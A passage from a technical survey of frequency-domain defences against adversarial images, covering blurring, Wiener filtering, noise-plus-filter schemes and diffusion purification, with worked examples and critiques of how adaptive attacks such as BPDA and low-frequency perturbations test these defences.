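*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) applies the filter inside the network to defend a traffic-sign classifier against an attack that places black and white stickers on a stop sign. The Fourier spectra of a clean sign and a stickered one looked much alike, so Raju and Lipasti doubted that filtering the image would help. But the stickers caused sharp spikes in the feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network's first layer produces, so they blurred each map separately.

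They compared the two positions on 40 photographs of stop signs, computing stickers on the undefended network and testing them on the filtered versions. The attack success rate is the share of photographs whose label the attack changes.

| Filter | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 |
| 3 × 3 blur on the image | 100 | 87.5 |
| 5 × 5 blur on the image | 100 | 67.5 |
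| 3 × 3 blur on the feature maps | 100 | 65 |
| 5 × 5 blur on the feature maps | 87.5 | 17.5 |

Blurring the feature maps looks much more effective than blurring the image, but the same kernel size can blur the two by different amounts. Away from the borders, blurring the output of a plain convolution gives the same result as blurring its input, because convolutions can be applied in either order. The difference must come from something else in the first layer, such as its nonlinearity or a step that shrinks the map. If the map is half as wide as the image, a 5 × 5 blur on it covers about a 10 × 10 area of the image. A fairer comparison would use filters that reduce clean accuracy by the same amount, but only the strongest filter reduced it at all.

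Raju and Lipasti then trained networks to do their own smoothing. Some had an added filter layer with learned weights. For others, they instead penalised rapid variation in the first feature maps during training. One penalty measured the high-frequency part of each map, and another measured its total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values.

An attacker with full access to the weights first attacked these networks, then tried an adaptive attack fitted to each defence. The adaptive attack restricted the stickers to low frequencies for the filter layers, and added the same penalty to its loss for the penalties. The table gives the success rate for the most successful of 17 target classes.

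| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Success with full access (%) | Success of adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Learned 5 × 5 filter | 86.3 | 47.5 | 75.0 |
| Learned 7 × 7 filter | 87.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| High-frequency penalty | 84.5 | 10.0 | 47.5 |
| Total-variation penalty | 85.6 | 17.5 | 20.0 |

The network with the high-frequency penalty seemed the most robust under the first attack, which had a 10% success rate, but the second, adaptive attack had a 47.5% success rate against it. The network with the 7 × 7 filter appeared more robust under the adaptive attack only because that attack was badly tuned. Restricting the attack more tightly to low frequencies raised its success rate against this network to 35%.

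Raju and Lipasti conclude that total variation gives real robustness and treat the adaptive results as upper bounds on the attack's success, but a better attack might succeed more often. The adaptive attack on this network may have been unnecessarily weak, because its total-variation term favours smooth feature maps even though the trained network doesn't block rough ones at test time. Its perturbations were about a fifth of the size of those from the first attack.

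The defence also depends on how much of the image the perturbation covers. PGD with ten steps at 8/255, which can alter every pixel, succeeded 100% of the time on all the filtered and penalised networks. Blurring can dilute a small sticker by mixing it with the values around it, but this doesn't help when those values are adversarial too.

### Defence-aware tests in 2026

*Dithering Defense* (2026) combines a Gaussian blur with dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With two levels, dithering alone reduced clean accuracy to 27.52%. Blurring the dithered images raised it to 89.25%, and raised accuracy under SIA, an attack made without knowledge of the defence, from 27.79% to 80.21%. The blur, a low-pass filter, is easier to justify here than usual because the defender added the high-frequency grain and knows it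 needs removing.

The paper also tests an attacker who knows about the dithering. This attacker lowered the segmentation score by at most 1.4 points. The attack varies the assumed number of colour levels and how often it applies dithering during the search, and it uses an approximate gradient to get past the rounding. Neither setting describes the blur. If the attack left the blur out of its calculations, the small loss shows little about how well the filter resists an attacker who includes it.

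*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) uses wavelets to find suspicious regions of an image. One of its three adaptive attacks follows the gradient of the whole defended model, another targets the module that detects adversarial regions, and the third limits the range of pixel values the attacker may use. Against an ordinarily trained model, the third attack produced adversarial patterns with smaller wavelet coefficients than those of clean image patches, so such attacks do not need large coefficients.

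An attacker can also weaken a filter's effect without knowing which filter the defender uses. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks commercial models that process both images and text. It reduces the high-frequency part of the gradient while computing the perturbation, so more of the perturbation lies at low frequencies. After JPEG compression, Gaussian smoothing or cropping, this attack succeeded more often than the strongest earlier attack on all three models tested.

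The paper attributes the advantage to the lower frequencies, which low-pass filters leave in place. That probably explains part of it, but the advantage was clearest under JPEG and cropping, at 9 to 16 points, and less clear under Gaussian smoothing, the purest low-pass filter of the three. The 16-point gain came from cropping, which does not filter frequencies. The perturbations may therefore be harder to disrupt for reasons other than their spectrum.

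## Wiener filter reconstruction

A Wiener filter is a Fourier mask whose gains are calculated instead of set by a chosen cut-off. At each frequency, the designer compares the power of the image with that of the noise and picks the gain that minimises the average squared error. Norbert Wiener developed the method in the 1940s for ordinary noise, which, unlike an adversarial perturbation, is not designed to cause a particular error.

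### The best gain at one frequency

Let $X$ be the clean image's Fourier coefficient at some frequency and $R$ the coefficient of the noise, so the defender receives $Y = X + R$. The filter multiplies $Y$ by a gain $G$, and the error in the result is

$$X - G(X + R) = (1 - G)X - GR.$$

Suppose that $X$ and $R$ both average zero and are uncorrelated. Let $S$ be the average of $|X|^2$, the signal power, and $N$ the average of $|R|^2$, the noise power. The cross terms then average out, and the mean squared error is

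$$E(G) = (1-G)^2 S + G^2 N.$$

The first term is damage to the image and the second is noise that gets through. Setting the derivative $-2(1-G)S + 2GN$ to zero gives

$$G = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad E_{\min} = \frac{SN}{S+N}.$$

The gain is close to 1 at frequencies where the image is much stronger than the noise and close to 0 where the image is much weaker. The next table applies the formula to an image with three frequencies of decreasing power and noise that has the same power at all three.

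| Signal power | Noise power | Gain | Error without filter | Error with filter | Error on a clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2.40 | 0.34 |

The filter lowers the total error by only 20%, and most of that reduction comes from the weakest frequency. A sharp low-pass mask that deleted that frequency would not lower the error, because it would remove one unit of noise but also lose one unit of image. The Wiener filter does better by keeping half of each.

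The last column gives the error that the same gains introduce when the image is clean. This error is 0.34, about a ninth of the error that the noise would have caused. The filter therefore meets the condition $g(x) \approx x$ only approximately, and does so best when the assumed noise is weak.

### Three filters with the same name

The filter above uses one table of gains for the whole picture. Some of the defences below use a different filter that is also called a Wiener filter.

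The local adaptive Wiener filter works directly on pixels. It measures the mean $\mu$ and the variance $v$ of the brightness in a small window around each pixel, and replaces the pixel's value $y$ with

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \frac{\max(v - s^2,\, 0)}{v}\,(y - \mu),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. The fraction is the same gain as before, since $v$ estimates signal plus noise and $v - s^2$ estimates the signal. Take noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, so that $s^2$ is about 0.001. On a blank wall the noise accounts for all the variance, the gain is about 0, and the filter replaces each pixel with the local average. In a window that is half at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the variance is about 0.09 and the gain about 0.99, so the edge stays sharp but keeps its noise.

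An attacker can use this behaviour by placing the perturbation on edges and texture, where it passes almost unchanged, or by making it strong in flat areas. In a flat area, a perturbation with four times the expected variance raises the gain from 0 to 0.75, so the filter removes less of a strong perturbation than of a weak one.

Wiener deconvolution restores a photograph that is blurred as well as noisy. If the blur multiplies each frequency by $H$, the best gain is

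$$G = \frac{H^*}{|H|^2 + N/S},$$

where $H^*$ is the complex conjugate of $H$. With no blur, $H$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $S/(S+N)$. Where the blur has cut a wave to a tenth of its strength and $N/S$ is 0.01, the gain is 5. Adversarial attacks of the usual kind add a perturbation without blurring the picture, so a defence that used deconvolution to correct a blur that never happened could amplify the perturbation.

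### Testing the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the image and the noise are uncorrelated. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image, so the two are dependent, although their correlation might still average out to zero. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, justify the assumption on the grounds that perturbations transfer between networks. Transfer is evidence that a perturbation does not depend entirely on one network, but it has little bearing on whether the perturbation is correlated with the image.

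Correlation can make the standard gain wrong in the worst direction. If $C$ is the average of the real part of $XR^*$, the best real-valued gain becomes

$$G = \frac{S + C}{S + N + 2C}.$$

Suppose an attack weakens one wave in the image by 20%, so that $R = -0.2X$. Restoring the wave requires a gain of 1.25. The noise power is $0.04S$, so the standard formula gives a gain of 0.96, which weakens the wave further, to 77% of its original strength.

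The filter also needs the signal-to-noise ratio to vary across frequencies. If the ratio is constant, the filter only dims the image, as it would against the ideal version of IFAP.

Minimising squared error also need not maximise the number of correct labels. For example, a classifier might decide by the sign of a single coefficient whose clean value is 1. An attack adds −1.2, leaving −0.2, and a gain of 0.5 changes this to −0.1. The squared error falls from 1.44 to 1.21, but the sign is still wrong, and no positive gain could correct it.

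### A Wiener filter for street scenes

Kapoor and colleagues tested the frequency-domain filter on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, instead of classifying the whole picture. Performance is measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels that the network labelled correctly is divided by the number that belong to the class in either the network's map or the true one. The mIoU is the average of these results across classes.

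The photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes at 2048 × 1024 pixels, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. Kapoor and colleagues used FCN, an early convolutional network that they trained themselves, and ICNet, a faster network that processes the picture at three resolutions. Without an attack, FCN scored 48.48% and ICNet 67.25%.

A defender who receives an attacked image has neither the clean image nor the perturbation, and so cannot calculate its signal and noise power. Kapoor and colleagues therefore built one fixed filter in advance:

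1. They attacked every training image and calculated the gain $S/(S+N)$ at each frequency from that image and its perturbation.
2. They averaged the gains over all the images, which gave one filter for each attack.
3. They averaged these filters over six attacks to get a combined filter.

Averaging gains does not generally give the filter with the least squared error. Suppose two images have noise power 1 at some frequency, and signal powers of 99 and 1. Their gains are 0.99 and 0.5, which average to about 0.75. Applying the averaged gain to both images produces a total error of about 7.6, whereas leaving them unfiltered produces an error of 2. The best shared gain is $100/102$, or 0.98, with an error of 1.96. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency to be similar across images. Street scenes from car cameras probably meet this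 condition better than unrelated photographs.

### Where the grid comes from

They expected similar ratios because of a pattern in the Fourier spectra. Attacks on ICNet left a regular grid absent from clean images. The grid looked much the same across images, attack goals, budgets and numbers of steps. Attacks on FCN left a box-shaped pattern instead.

Kapoor and colleagues traced the grid mainly to interpolation, which ICNet uses at six points to resize images and feature maps. When they replaced bilinear interpolation with more advanced methods, the grid weakened.

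Resizing can leave such a mark if, for example, a network's first step keeps every second pixel and drops the rest. The loss does not depend on the dropped pixels, so their gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient changes only the pixels that are kept. A constant shift applied only to those pixels, such as $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, has DFT coefficients $(2, 0, 2, 0)$, with equal components at zero frequency and the highest frequency. In two dimensions, repeated copies of the spectrum form a grid.

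This lets the filter target something more specific than high frequencies, but it also ties the filter to one network. A perturbation computed on FCN and transferred to ICNet would presumably have FCN's box and lack ICNet's grid. An attacker could also smooth the grid out of the gradient at each step.

### What the filter recovered

Kapoor and colleagues tested six attacks of 20 steps each. These came from four kinds of attack, two of which were run once against cars and once against pedestrians. On ICNet, each attack could change a pixel value by up to 10 out of 255. On FCN, three of the six could change it by up to 40. The attacks did not take the filter into account.

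The table gives the average mIoU over the six attacks. For ICNet, it also gives the mean squared error between the attacked and original images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The ideal filter uses the actual power spectra of each image and its perturbation, so a real defender could not build it. Non-local means smooths an image by replacing each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings.

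| Filter | ICNet clean (%) | ICNet attacked (%) | ICNet squared error | FCN clean (%) | FCN attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.25 | 40.24 | 78.76 | 48.48 | 25.25 |
| Ideal Wiener | 67.25 | 49.39 | 47.80 | 48.48 | 34.10 |
| Combined Wiener | 66.76 | 45.88 | 59.18 | 48.21 | 31.76 |
| Wiener from one attack | 65.54 | 48.16 | 65.96 | 48.12 | 31.92 |
| JPEG | 66.99 | 40.96 | 82.50 | 48.09 | 27.70 |
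| Non-local means | 65.50 | 46.04 | 60.71 | 48.03 | 29.17 |
| Combined Wiener and non-local means | 65.18 | 51.19 | 57.03 | 47.78 | 33.84 |

Kapoor and colleagues report that the combined filter raised mIoU under attack by about 6 points on ICNet and 3 on FCN, and lowered clean mIoU on ICNet by 0.5 points. The FCN gain is too low because their average of 28.56% without a filter includes the clean score, while their averages for the filters cover only the six attacks. Without a filter, the average over the attacks alone is 25.25%, so the gain is 6.5 points. The same correction increases the gains for the competing methods. JPEG, which seemed to lower FCN's score, raised it by about 2.5 points.

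Even so, the combined filter restored only 5.6 of the 27 points that ICNet lost to the attacks. The ideal filter restored 9.2, so better estimates of the power spectra could not have recovered the full loss. With the ideal filter, 61% of the squared error remained, which means the L2 norm of the error fell by only 22%.

The perturbation and the image overlap at too many frequencies. Correlation between them is unlikely to be the main obstacle. One of the attacks, Mopuri, computes a single perturbation without using any photograph, so the perturbation is independent of the image. The combined filter raised ICNet's score under Mopuri from 27.65% to 35.02%, which is similar to its effect on the image-specific attacks.

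The table also confirms that squared error is a poor guide to performance. Combining the Wiener filter with non-local means gave a higher mIoU on ICNet than the ideal filter, despite a larger squared error. The filter from one attack likewise had a larger error than the combined filter but a better score.

The success of that single-attack filter may simply reflect its strength, although Kapoor and colleagues take it as evidence that the filter generalises to attacks it was not built for. The filter changed clean ICNet images about twice as much as the combined filter, with a squared error of 23.99 against 11.38. A filter built from a different, weaker attack changed them much less, with a squared error of 4.38, and raised the average under attack by only 3 points. On ICNet, using the matching filter for each attack gave 47.14%, slightly below the 48.16% from using the stronger filter for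 all of them.

The designer also has to guess how strong the attack will be. When Kapoor and colleagues built the combined filter from perturbations with half the budget, its gain on ICNet shrank from 5.6 points to 3.3. This still beat JPEG, but non-local means, which needs no examples of attacks, gained 5.8 points.

### The test with BPDA

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a defence-aware attack on ICNet, using BPDA with momentum FGSM, one of the four attack methods, for 20 steps at a budget of 10/255. They report that, of all the single methods, the combined filter had the highest mIoU after this attack, and that adding non-local means raised the mIoU further.

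BPDA is unnecessary here because a Wiener filter with fixed gains is linear, so an attacker can use its exact gradient, as with a low-pass mask. Kapoor and colleagues say that they followed Shaham and colleagues, whose version of BPDA treats the transform as the identity. This approximation makes little difference where the gains are near 1, but it directs part of the perturbation to the frequencies that the filter suppresses.

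The attack also used the same settings for every defence. That makes the comparison even, but the best step size and number of steps may differ between filters. The result ranks the filters under one attack but doesn't show how low a well-tuned attack could push the score.

### Adding noise before the filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Wiener Filter and Natural Noise to Eliminate Adversarial Perturbation*, applied the local adaptive filter to image classification. They first added random noise to disturb the perturbation, then filtered the image. The filter uses one of several window sizes, depending on the image.

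In the paper's comparison with other defences, the method correctly classified between 91% and 95% of attacked images when the attacker did not know about it. Spatial smoothing, a much simpler filter, came within 2 to 7 percentage points of that accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | JPEG | Cropping, total variation and quilting | Spatial smoothing | Noise and adaptive Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.63 | 71.52 | 89.61 | 94.93 |
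| Carlini-Wagner | 71.85 | 70.51 | 85.15 | 91.74 |
| DeepFool | 71.88 | 71.47 | 88.76 | 90.68 |
| Defence-aware attack | 11.6 | 0 | 32.61 | 53.15 |

Under a defence-aware attack, accuracy fell to 53.15%. In another set of results from Wu and colleagues, probably also for defence-aware attacks, accuracy ranges from 62.8% to 82.3% across Inception v4, ResNet-v2 and VGG-16. Because the added noise differs each time, an attacker needs to average the gradient over many noise draws to find a reliable direction. Unless the attacks did this, these figures overstate the robustness.

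The high scores also depend on the choice of images. All three networks were about 99% accurate on what appear to be unattacked pictures, after the noise and the Wiener filter had been applied. VGG-16 normally labels a little over 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so Wu and colleagues probably tested only pictures that the networks already labelled correctly, or used an easier dataset.

They compared eight filters after adding four kinds of noise. On attacked images, the adaptive Wiener filter scored between 75% and 81% with three of the kinds and 93.87% with multiplicative noise, which grows with the brightness of the pixel. No other filter improved nearly as much with that noise. If the main results used multiplicative noise, as their scores suggest, much of the defence's success may come from combining it with this filter, an effect that the theory of the Wiener filter does not predict.

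The high-pass filter did worst in that comparison, scoring 6% to 10% on the apparently unattacked images and 0% on attacked ones. It removes overall brightness and shading but keeps the noise that Wu and colleagues had just added. Image derivatives do much the same, so these results show how badly a classifier can fail on such images without retraining, but not how well it would do if trained on them.

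Wu and colleagues' main figures do not separate the effect of the noise from that of the filter. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects for a similar defence, Gaussian noise combined with a bilateral filter, in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. A bilateral filter averages nearby pixels but gives less weight to those with a different brightness, so it smooths flat areas and spares edges, as the local Wiener filter does. Stalder and colleagues trained each network with its transform in place, whereas Wu and colleagues added their transform to existing networks.

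| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean | L-infinity attack, 0.03 | Attack averaged over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transform | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5 | 28.1 | 15.1 |

The filter alone gave almost no protection, but it added 11 points when applied after the noise. Averaging the attack over the noise removed about half of the apparent robustness in each case. These results support Wu and colleagues' decision to filter after adding noise, and suggest that their adaptive filter would do little by itself against a strong attack.

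Stalder and colleagues got much higher accuracy when they added the transform to adversarial training. For one large network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 64.40% to 73.08%, or to 70.9% with the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness. They also wrote an attack on their own defence that approximates the filter's gradient and leaves out the noise. Under this attack, the transform still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. The improvement did not grow at larger budgets, although it had under the other attacks, and they suspect that part of that earlier growth came from the filter making gradients hard to use.

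### Using the filter to detect attacks

A Wiener filter can also help detect attacks. If filtering changes the classifier's output more for attacked images than for clean ones, a large change suggests an attack even when the filter fails to restore the right label.

Gao (2020), in *Improved Detection of Adversarial Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, passed each picture through MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, before and after filtering. The detector's score was the distance between the five highest class probabilities in the two outputs, and a standard learning algorithm used this score to classify the picture as adversarial or not. On a mixture of two attacks, the detector caught 66% of FGSM images and 68% of images from the basic iterative method with the Wiener filter, compared with 60% and 54% with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

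These differences are small, given that the attacked images came from only 100 photographs and half of the data went to training. The comparison is also uneven, because the Wiener filter's best results in the tests on single attacks, 66% and 74%, came from a support vector machine, which Gao did not try with the median filter. With the three algorithms used for both filters, the median filter did better on FGSM (68% to 54%) and the Wiener filter did better on the iterative attack (58% to 48%).

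It is unclear how much Wiener filtering took place, because Gao gives the deconvolution formula with a constant $K$ in place of $N/S$ but no value for $K$ or for the blur $H$. With no blur, the filter's gain is $1/(1+K)$ at every frequency, which only dims the picture. Gao also converted the pictures to greyscale for the Wiener filter, and the loss of colour would change a classifier's output with or without an attack.

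### Estimators that are not linear

The Wiener filter has the lowest mean squared error of any linear filter, but a nonlinear filter can do better. Several clean values could usually have produced a received value $y$. The estimator with the lowest mean squared error, linear or nonlinear, is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = y]$, which averages these clean values weighted by their probability given $y$.

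If signal and noise are both Gaussian, the conditional mean is $Gy$ with $G = S/(S+N)$, and no other method has a lower mean squared error than the Wiener filter. Photographs are not Gaussian, and a nonlinear method can do better on non-Gaussian images such as a page of black text on white paper. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise adds or subtracts 0.4, a black pixel is received as −0.4 or 0.4 and a white one as 0.6 or 1.4. Rounding to the nearer of 0 and 1 recovers every pixel. The best linear filter, with a gain of 0.61 around the mean of 0.5, turns 0.4 into 0.44 and 0.6 into 0.56, and leaves a mean squared error of 0.098.

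The rounding works because the estimator uses knowledge of what clean pages look like. Unlike a linear filter, however, rounding lets an attacker who can push a pixel across the midpoint turn a slight change into a complete error. For example, a received value of 0.49 becomes 0, while one of 0.51 becomes 1.

Nobody can write down the conditional mean for photographs, but a network can learn to approximate it from examples. Diffusion models do this for Gaussian noise of many strengths. For noise of variance $N$, the conditional mean satisfies

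$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Y = y] = y + N\,\nabla_y \log p(y),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient term, called the score, points towards more probable images, and the network learns to estimate it. In the Gaussian case the score is $-y/(S+N)$, and the formula gives back the Wiener filter.

Diffusion purification uses such a model as a transform. It first adds Gaussian noise to the received image $x'$:

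$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the time $t$ increases. It then removes noise in many small steps, using the learned score at each. The added noise should be strong enough to drown the perturbation and weak enough to leave the object recognisable. The reasoning is similar to that of Wu and colleagues, with a learned model of photographs in place of a local mean and variance.

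Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested purification against perturbations of an image's Fourier magnitudes, Fourier phases, pixels, and two combinations of these. The magnitude attack multiplies each coefficient by a factor, so it produces the correlated noise for which the Wiener gain can be wrong. The perturbations lay mainly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at middle to low frequencies for the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, so the test is hard for any fixed mask. Results in the table are averaged over the five attacks on ImageNet.

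| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Attacked | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.6 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

After purification, the transformers were nearly as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, and ResNet-50 was within five points. Results hardly varied with the part of the image that the attacker had changed. For ResNet-50, accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 67.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points. (Amerehi and Healy give larger figures, such as 8.62% for ResNet-50, because they express the fall as a share of the original accuracy.)

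No linear filter in this section recovered as much, but the attackers here did not know about the purifier. The attack's loss contained only the classifier's output and a heavy penalty on distance from the original image, so nothing in it favoured perturbations that survive added noise. Amerehi and Healy also compare purification with adversarial training, and report 66.2% for purification and 39.5% for adversarial training on ResNet-50. As with *DAD*, the attack targeted the whole of the adversarially trained defence but only the classifier in the purification defence.

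The defender must set the amount of added noise, like the noise power in a Wiener filter, without knowing the size of the perturbation. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024), which proposes a rival defence for face recognition, argues that a fixed amount of noise may fail to cover a large perturbation and that the noise can alter facial features a classifier needs. It also describes existing diffusion-based defences as ineffective against adaptive attacks.

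## Attackers who know the transform

An attacker who knows a fixed linear filter can calculate the exact gradient of the filter and classifier together, and can confine the perturbation to frequencies that the filter lets through. Thresholds and random noise interfere with gradients, but several defences that relied on them failed against attacks that took them into account.

### The gradient of a filtered classifier

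Low-pass masks, first differences and Wiener filters with fixed gains are all linear. If $A$ is the matrix by which such a filter multiplies the image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(Ax, y) = A^{\mathsf{T}} q,$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the bare classifier's loss at the filtered image $Ax$.

A sharp mask keeps some frequencies whole and deletes the rest. Such a filter is a projection $P$, because filtering twice has the same effect as filtering once ($PP = P$). The matrix is also symmetric ($P^{\mathsf{T}} = P$), so the gradient becomes $Pq$, and the attacker gets the classifier's own gradient with the deleted frequencies removed.

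Suppose a filter on four pixels deletes only the finest stripes, and the classifier's gradient is $q = (4, 0, 2, 2)$. This gradient is the sum of $(3, 1, 1, 3)$, which the filter keeps, and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which it deletes. An attacker who ignored the filter would use part of the L2 budget on the second pattern, which never reaches the classifier. An attacker who differentiates through the filter gets the gradient $(3, 1, 1, 3)$ and can use the whole budget in that direction.

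Any perturbation $r$ made only of kept frequencies satisfies $Pr = r$, so

$$f(P(x + r)) = f(Px + r).$$

The filter blurs the photograph but doesn't change a perturbation confined to the frequencies it keeps. A mask that keeps 15% of the coefficients, like Shaham and colleagues', would reduce noise spread evenly across all the coefficients to about 39% of its L2 norm, but wouldn't weaken such a perturbation at all.

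The filter can still force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, because it removes some of the directions the attacker could have used. For a small L2 budget $\epsilon$, the best perturbation raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|q\|_2$ without a filter and $\epsilon\|Pq\|_2$ with one. In the four-pixel example, the filter reduces this increase from $4.9\epsilon$ to $4.5\epsilon$. If a gradient's energy were spread evenly over all frequencies, the 15% mask would reduce the increase to 39% of its unfiltered value, and the attacker would need a perturbation about 2.6 times as large for the same effect. This estimate assumes that the classifier is equally sensitive on blurred and unblurred pictures. An ordinary classifier may be easier to fool on blurred pictures, since it did not train on them.

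Under an L-infinity budget, moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ creates abrupt jumps, which contain some high frequencies. But broad stripes at $\pm\epsilon$ lose little when a filter removes those frequencies. In the eight-pixel row from earlier, which jumps once from dark to light, the slowest wave alone held about 85% of the energy in the variation.

### The price of staying at low frequencies

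How much larger the perturbation must be depends on how the classifier's sensitivity varies with frequency. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* measures this by restricting the Carlini-Wagner attack to the lowest DCT frequencies of 224 × 224-pixel photographs. The classifier had no filter. The table's last column compares the perturbation's size with that of the unrestricted attack, using the square root of the mean squared error.

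| Share of frequencies available | Dimensions | Attack success (%) | Mean squared error | Relative L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100.0 | 0.0000278 | 1.0 |
| 1/64 | 2,352 | 100.0 | 0.0000694 | 1.6 |
| 1/256 | 588 | 95.5 | 0.000161 | 2.4 |
| 1/1,024 | 147 | 56.0 | 0.000156 | 2.4 |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image. An evenly spread gradient would have required a perturbation eight times as large, but the actual perturbation was only about 1.6 times as large. The typical pixel change rose from 1.3/255 to 2.1/255, still far below the usual budget of 8/255.

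The waves in that 1/64 are all longer than about 11 pixels. Shaham and colleagues' mask removes only waves shorter than about 4.6 pixels, so it would leave such a perturbation almost unchanged. A defender could block the perturbation by lowering the cut-off, but that would blur the photograph until only objects larger than the blocked waves remained recognisable.

The smaller search space might itself help an attack, whichever frequencies it contains. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by restricting an iterative attack to equally large sets of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Their targets included the four best defences from the NIPS 2017 competition. Each put a preprocessing step in front of an adversarially trained network: a learned denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of small geometric changes,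 or median smoothing.

The low-frequency version outperformed the other three in every setting. It still beat the unrestricted attack by a wide margin when it used the gradients of the adversarially trained network but ignored the preprocessing. The winning defence used a denoiser trained to remove adversarial noise, but low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the denoiser as without it. An attacker who guesses that a defence removes fine detail can therefore often get past it while knowing very little else about it.

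Two other results from Sharma and colleagues limit this conclusion. Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker against an undefended network, as expected from the projection argument, because the restriction removed useful directions when there was no filter to avoid. They also found no comparable advantage on CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 images have a much narrower range between coarse and fine detail.

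### Classifiers trained on filtered signals

In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier trained on filtered data would learn to ignore perturbations inside the band. They used one dataset of one-second recordings of ten spoken commands and another of voltage measurements from 20 household devices. A ResNet-18 classified each signal from its spectrogram, a picture of how the strength of each frequency changes over time.

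Their attack learns a single perturbation that works on many signals. A penalty discourages the attacked signal from having more than twice the clean signal's strength at any frequency. They computed the perturbation on a classifier that used unfiltered data. They then trained separate classifiers on data filtered at different cut-offs, and passed the attacked signals through each classifier's filter before classification.

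| Attack success (%) | Ordinary attacks, no effective filtering | Ordinary attacks, lowest cut-offs | In-band attack, any cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 40 | below 20 | at least 32 |
| Household devices | 70 | below 40 | about 82 on average |

The ordinary attacks, FGSM and an older universal perturbation, had much of their energy at high frequencies, which filtering removed. The in-band attack kept most of its effect even though the classifiers had been retrained on filtered signals.

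These figures probably underestimate what a fully informed attacker could do, since Coda and colleagues never used the retrained classifiers' gradients. But the figures also understate how much power the attack needs. To make the comparison fair, Coda and colleagues set each attack's strength so that all had similar success without filtering. On the household devices, FGSM did more damage than the in-band attack at equal strength, so the in-band attack was presumably given more power in this test.

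In a study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues tested an image defence called the "robust sparse Fourier transform" against an attacker who knew everything about it. The defence rebuilds each image from its largest DCT coefficients and uses a classifier trained on the rebuilt images. It was designed to stop attacks that change only a few pixels but may change them a lot. Its developers claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could alter 55 pixels. This was implausible, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit.

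The original evaluation computed perturbations on the bare classifier and then applied the transform. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran a standard attack on the transform and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier, a difference within the margin of error. A change to one isolated pixel spreads its energy across the whole spectrum, so most of it should lie outside any narrow band. The result counts against Fourier defences because the attack still succeeded by changing a few jointly chosen pixels.

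### Thresholds and randomness

Some transforms contain a step with no useful gradient. For example, when a transform reduces each pixel to one of eight levels, the gradient is zero where the output stays constant and undefined where it jumps to another level. Rounding in JPEG compression and the thresholds in an edge detector create the same problem.

Athalye and colleagues call such gradients "shattered" and introduced BPDA to replace them. If a transform leaves most pictures nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute is the gradient of the identity function. This direction is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps the errors barely weaken the attack.

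Thermometer encoding shows how much a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness. It replaces each pixel value with a series of bits, each recording whether the value exceeds a particular threshold. Under its developers' own attack, an ordinary classifier with this encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. With BPDA, accuracy fell to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget. The encoding had disrupted the first attack's search without making harmful perturbations rarer.

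Thresholds can also give real protection, and BPDA left Sun and colleagues' edge classifiers with substantial accuracy on clothing and faces. To tell real protection from a disrupted search, Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

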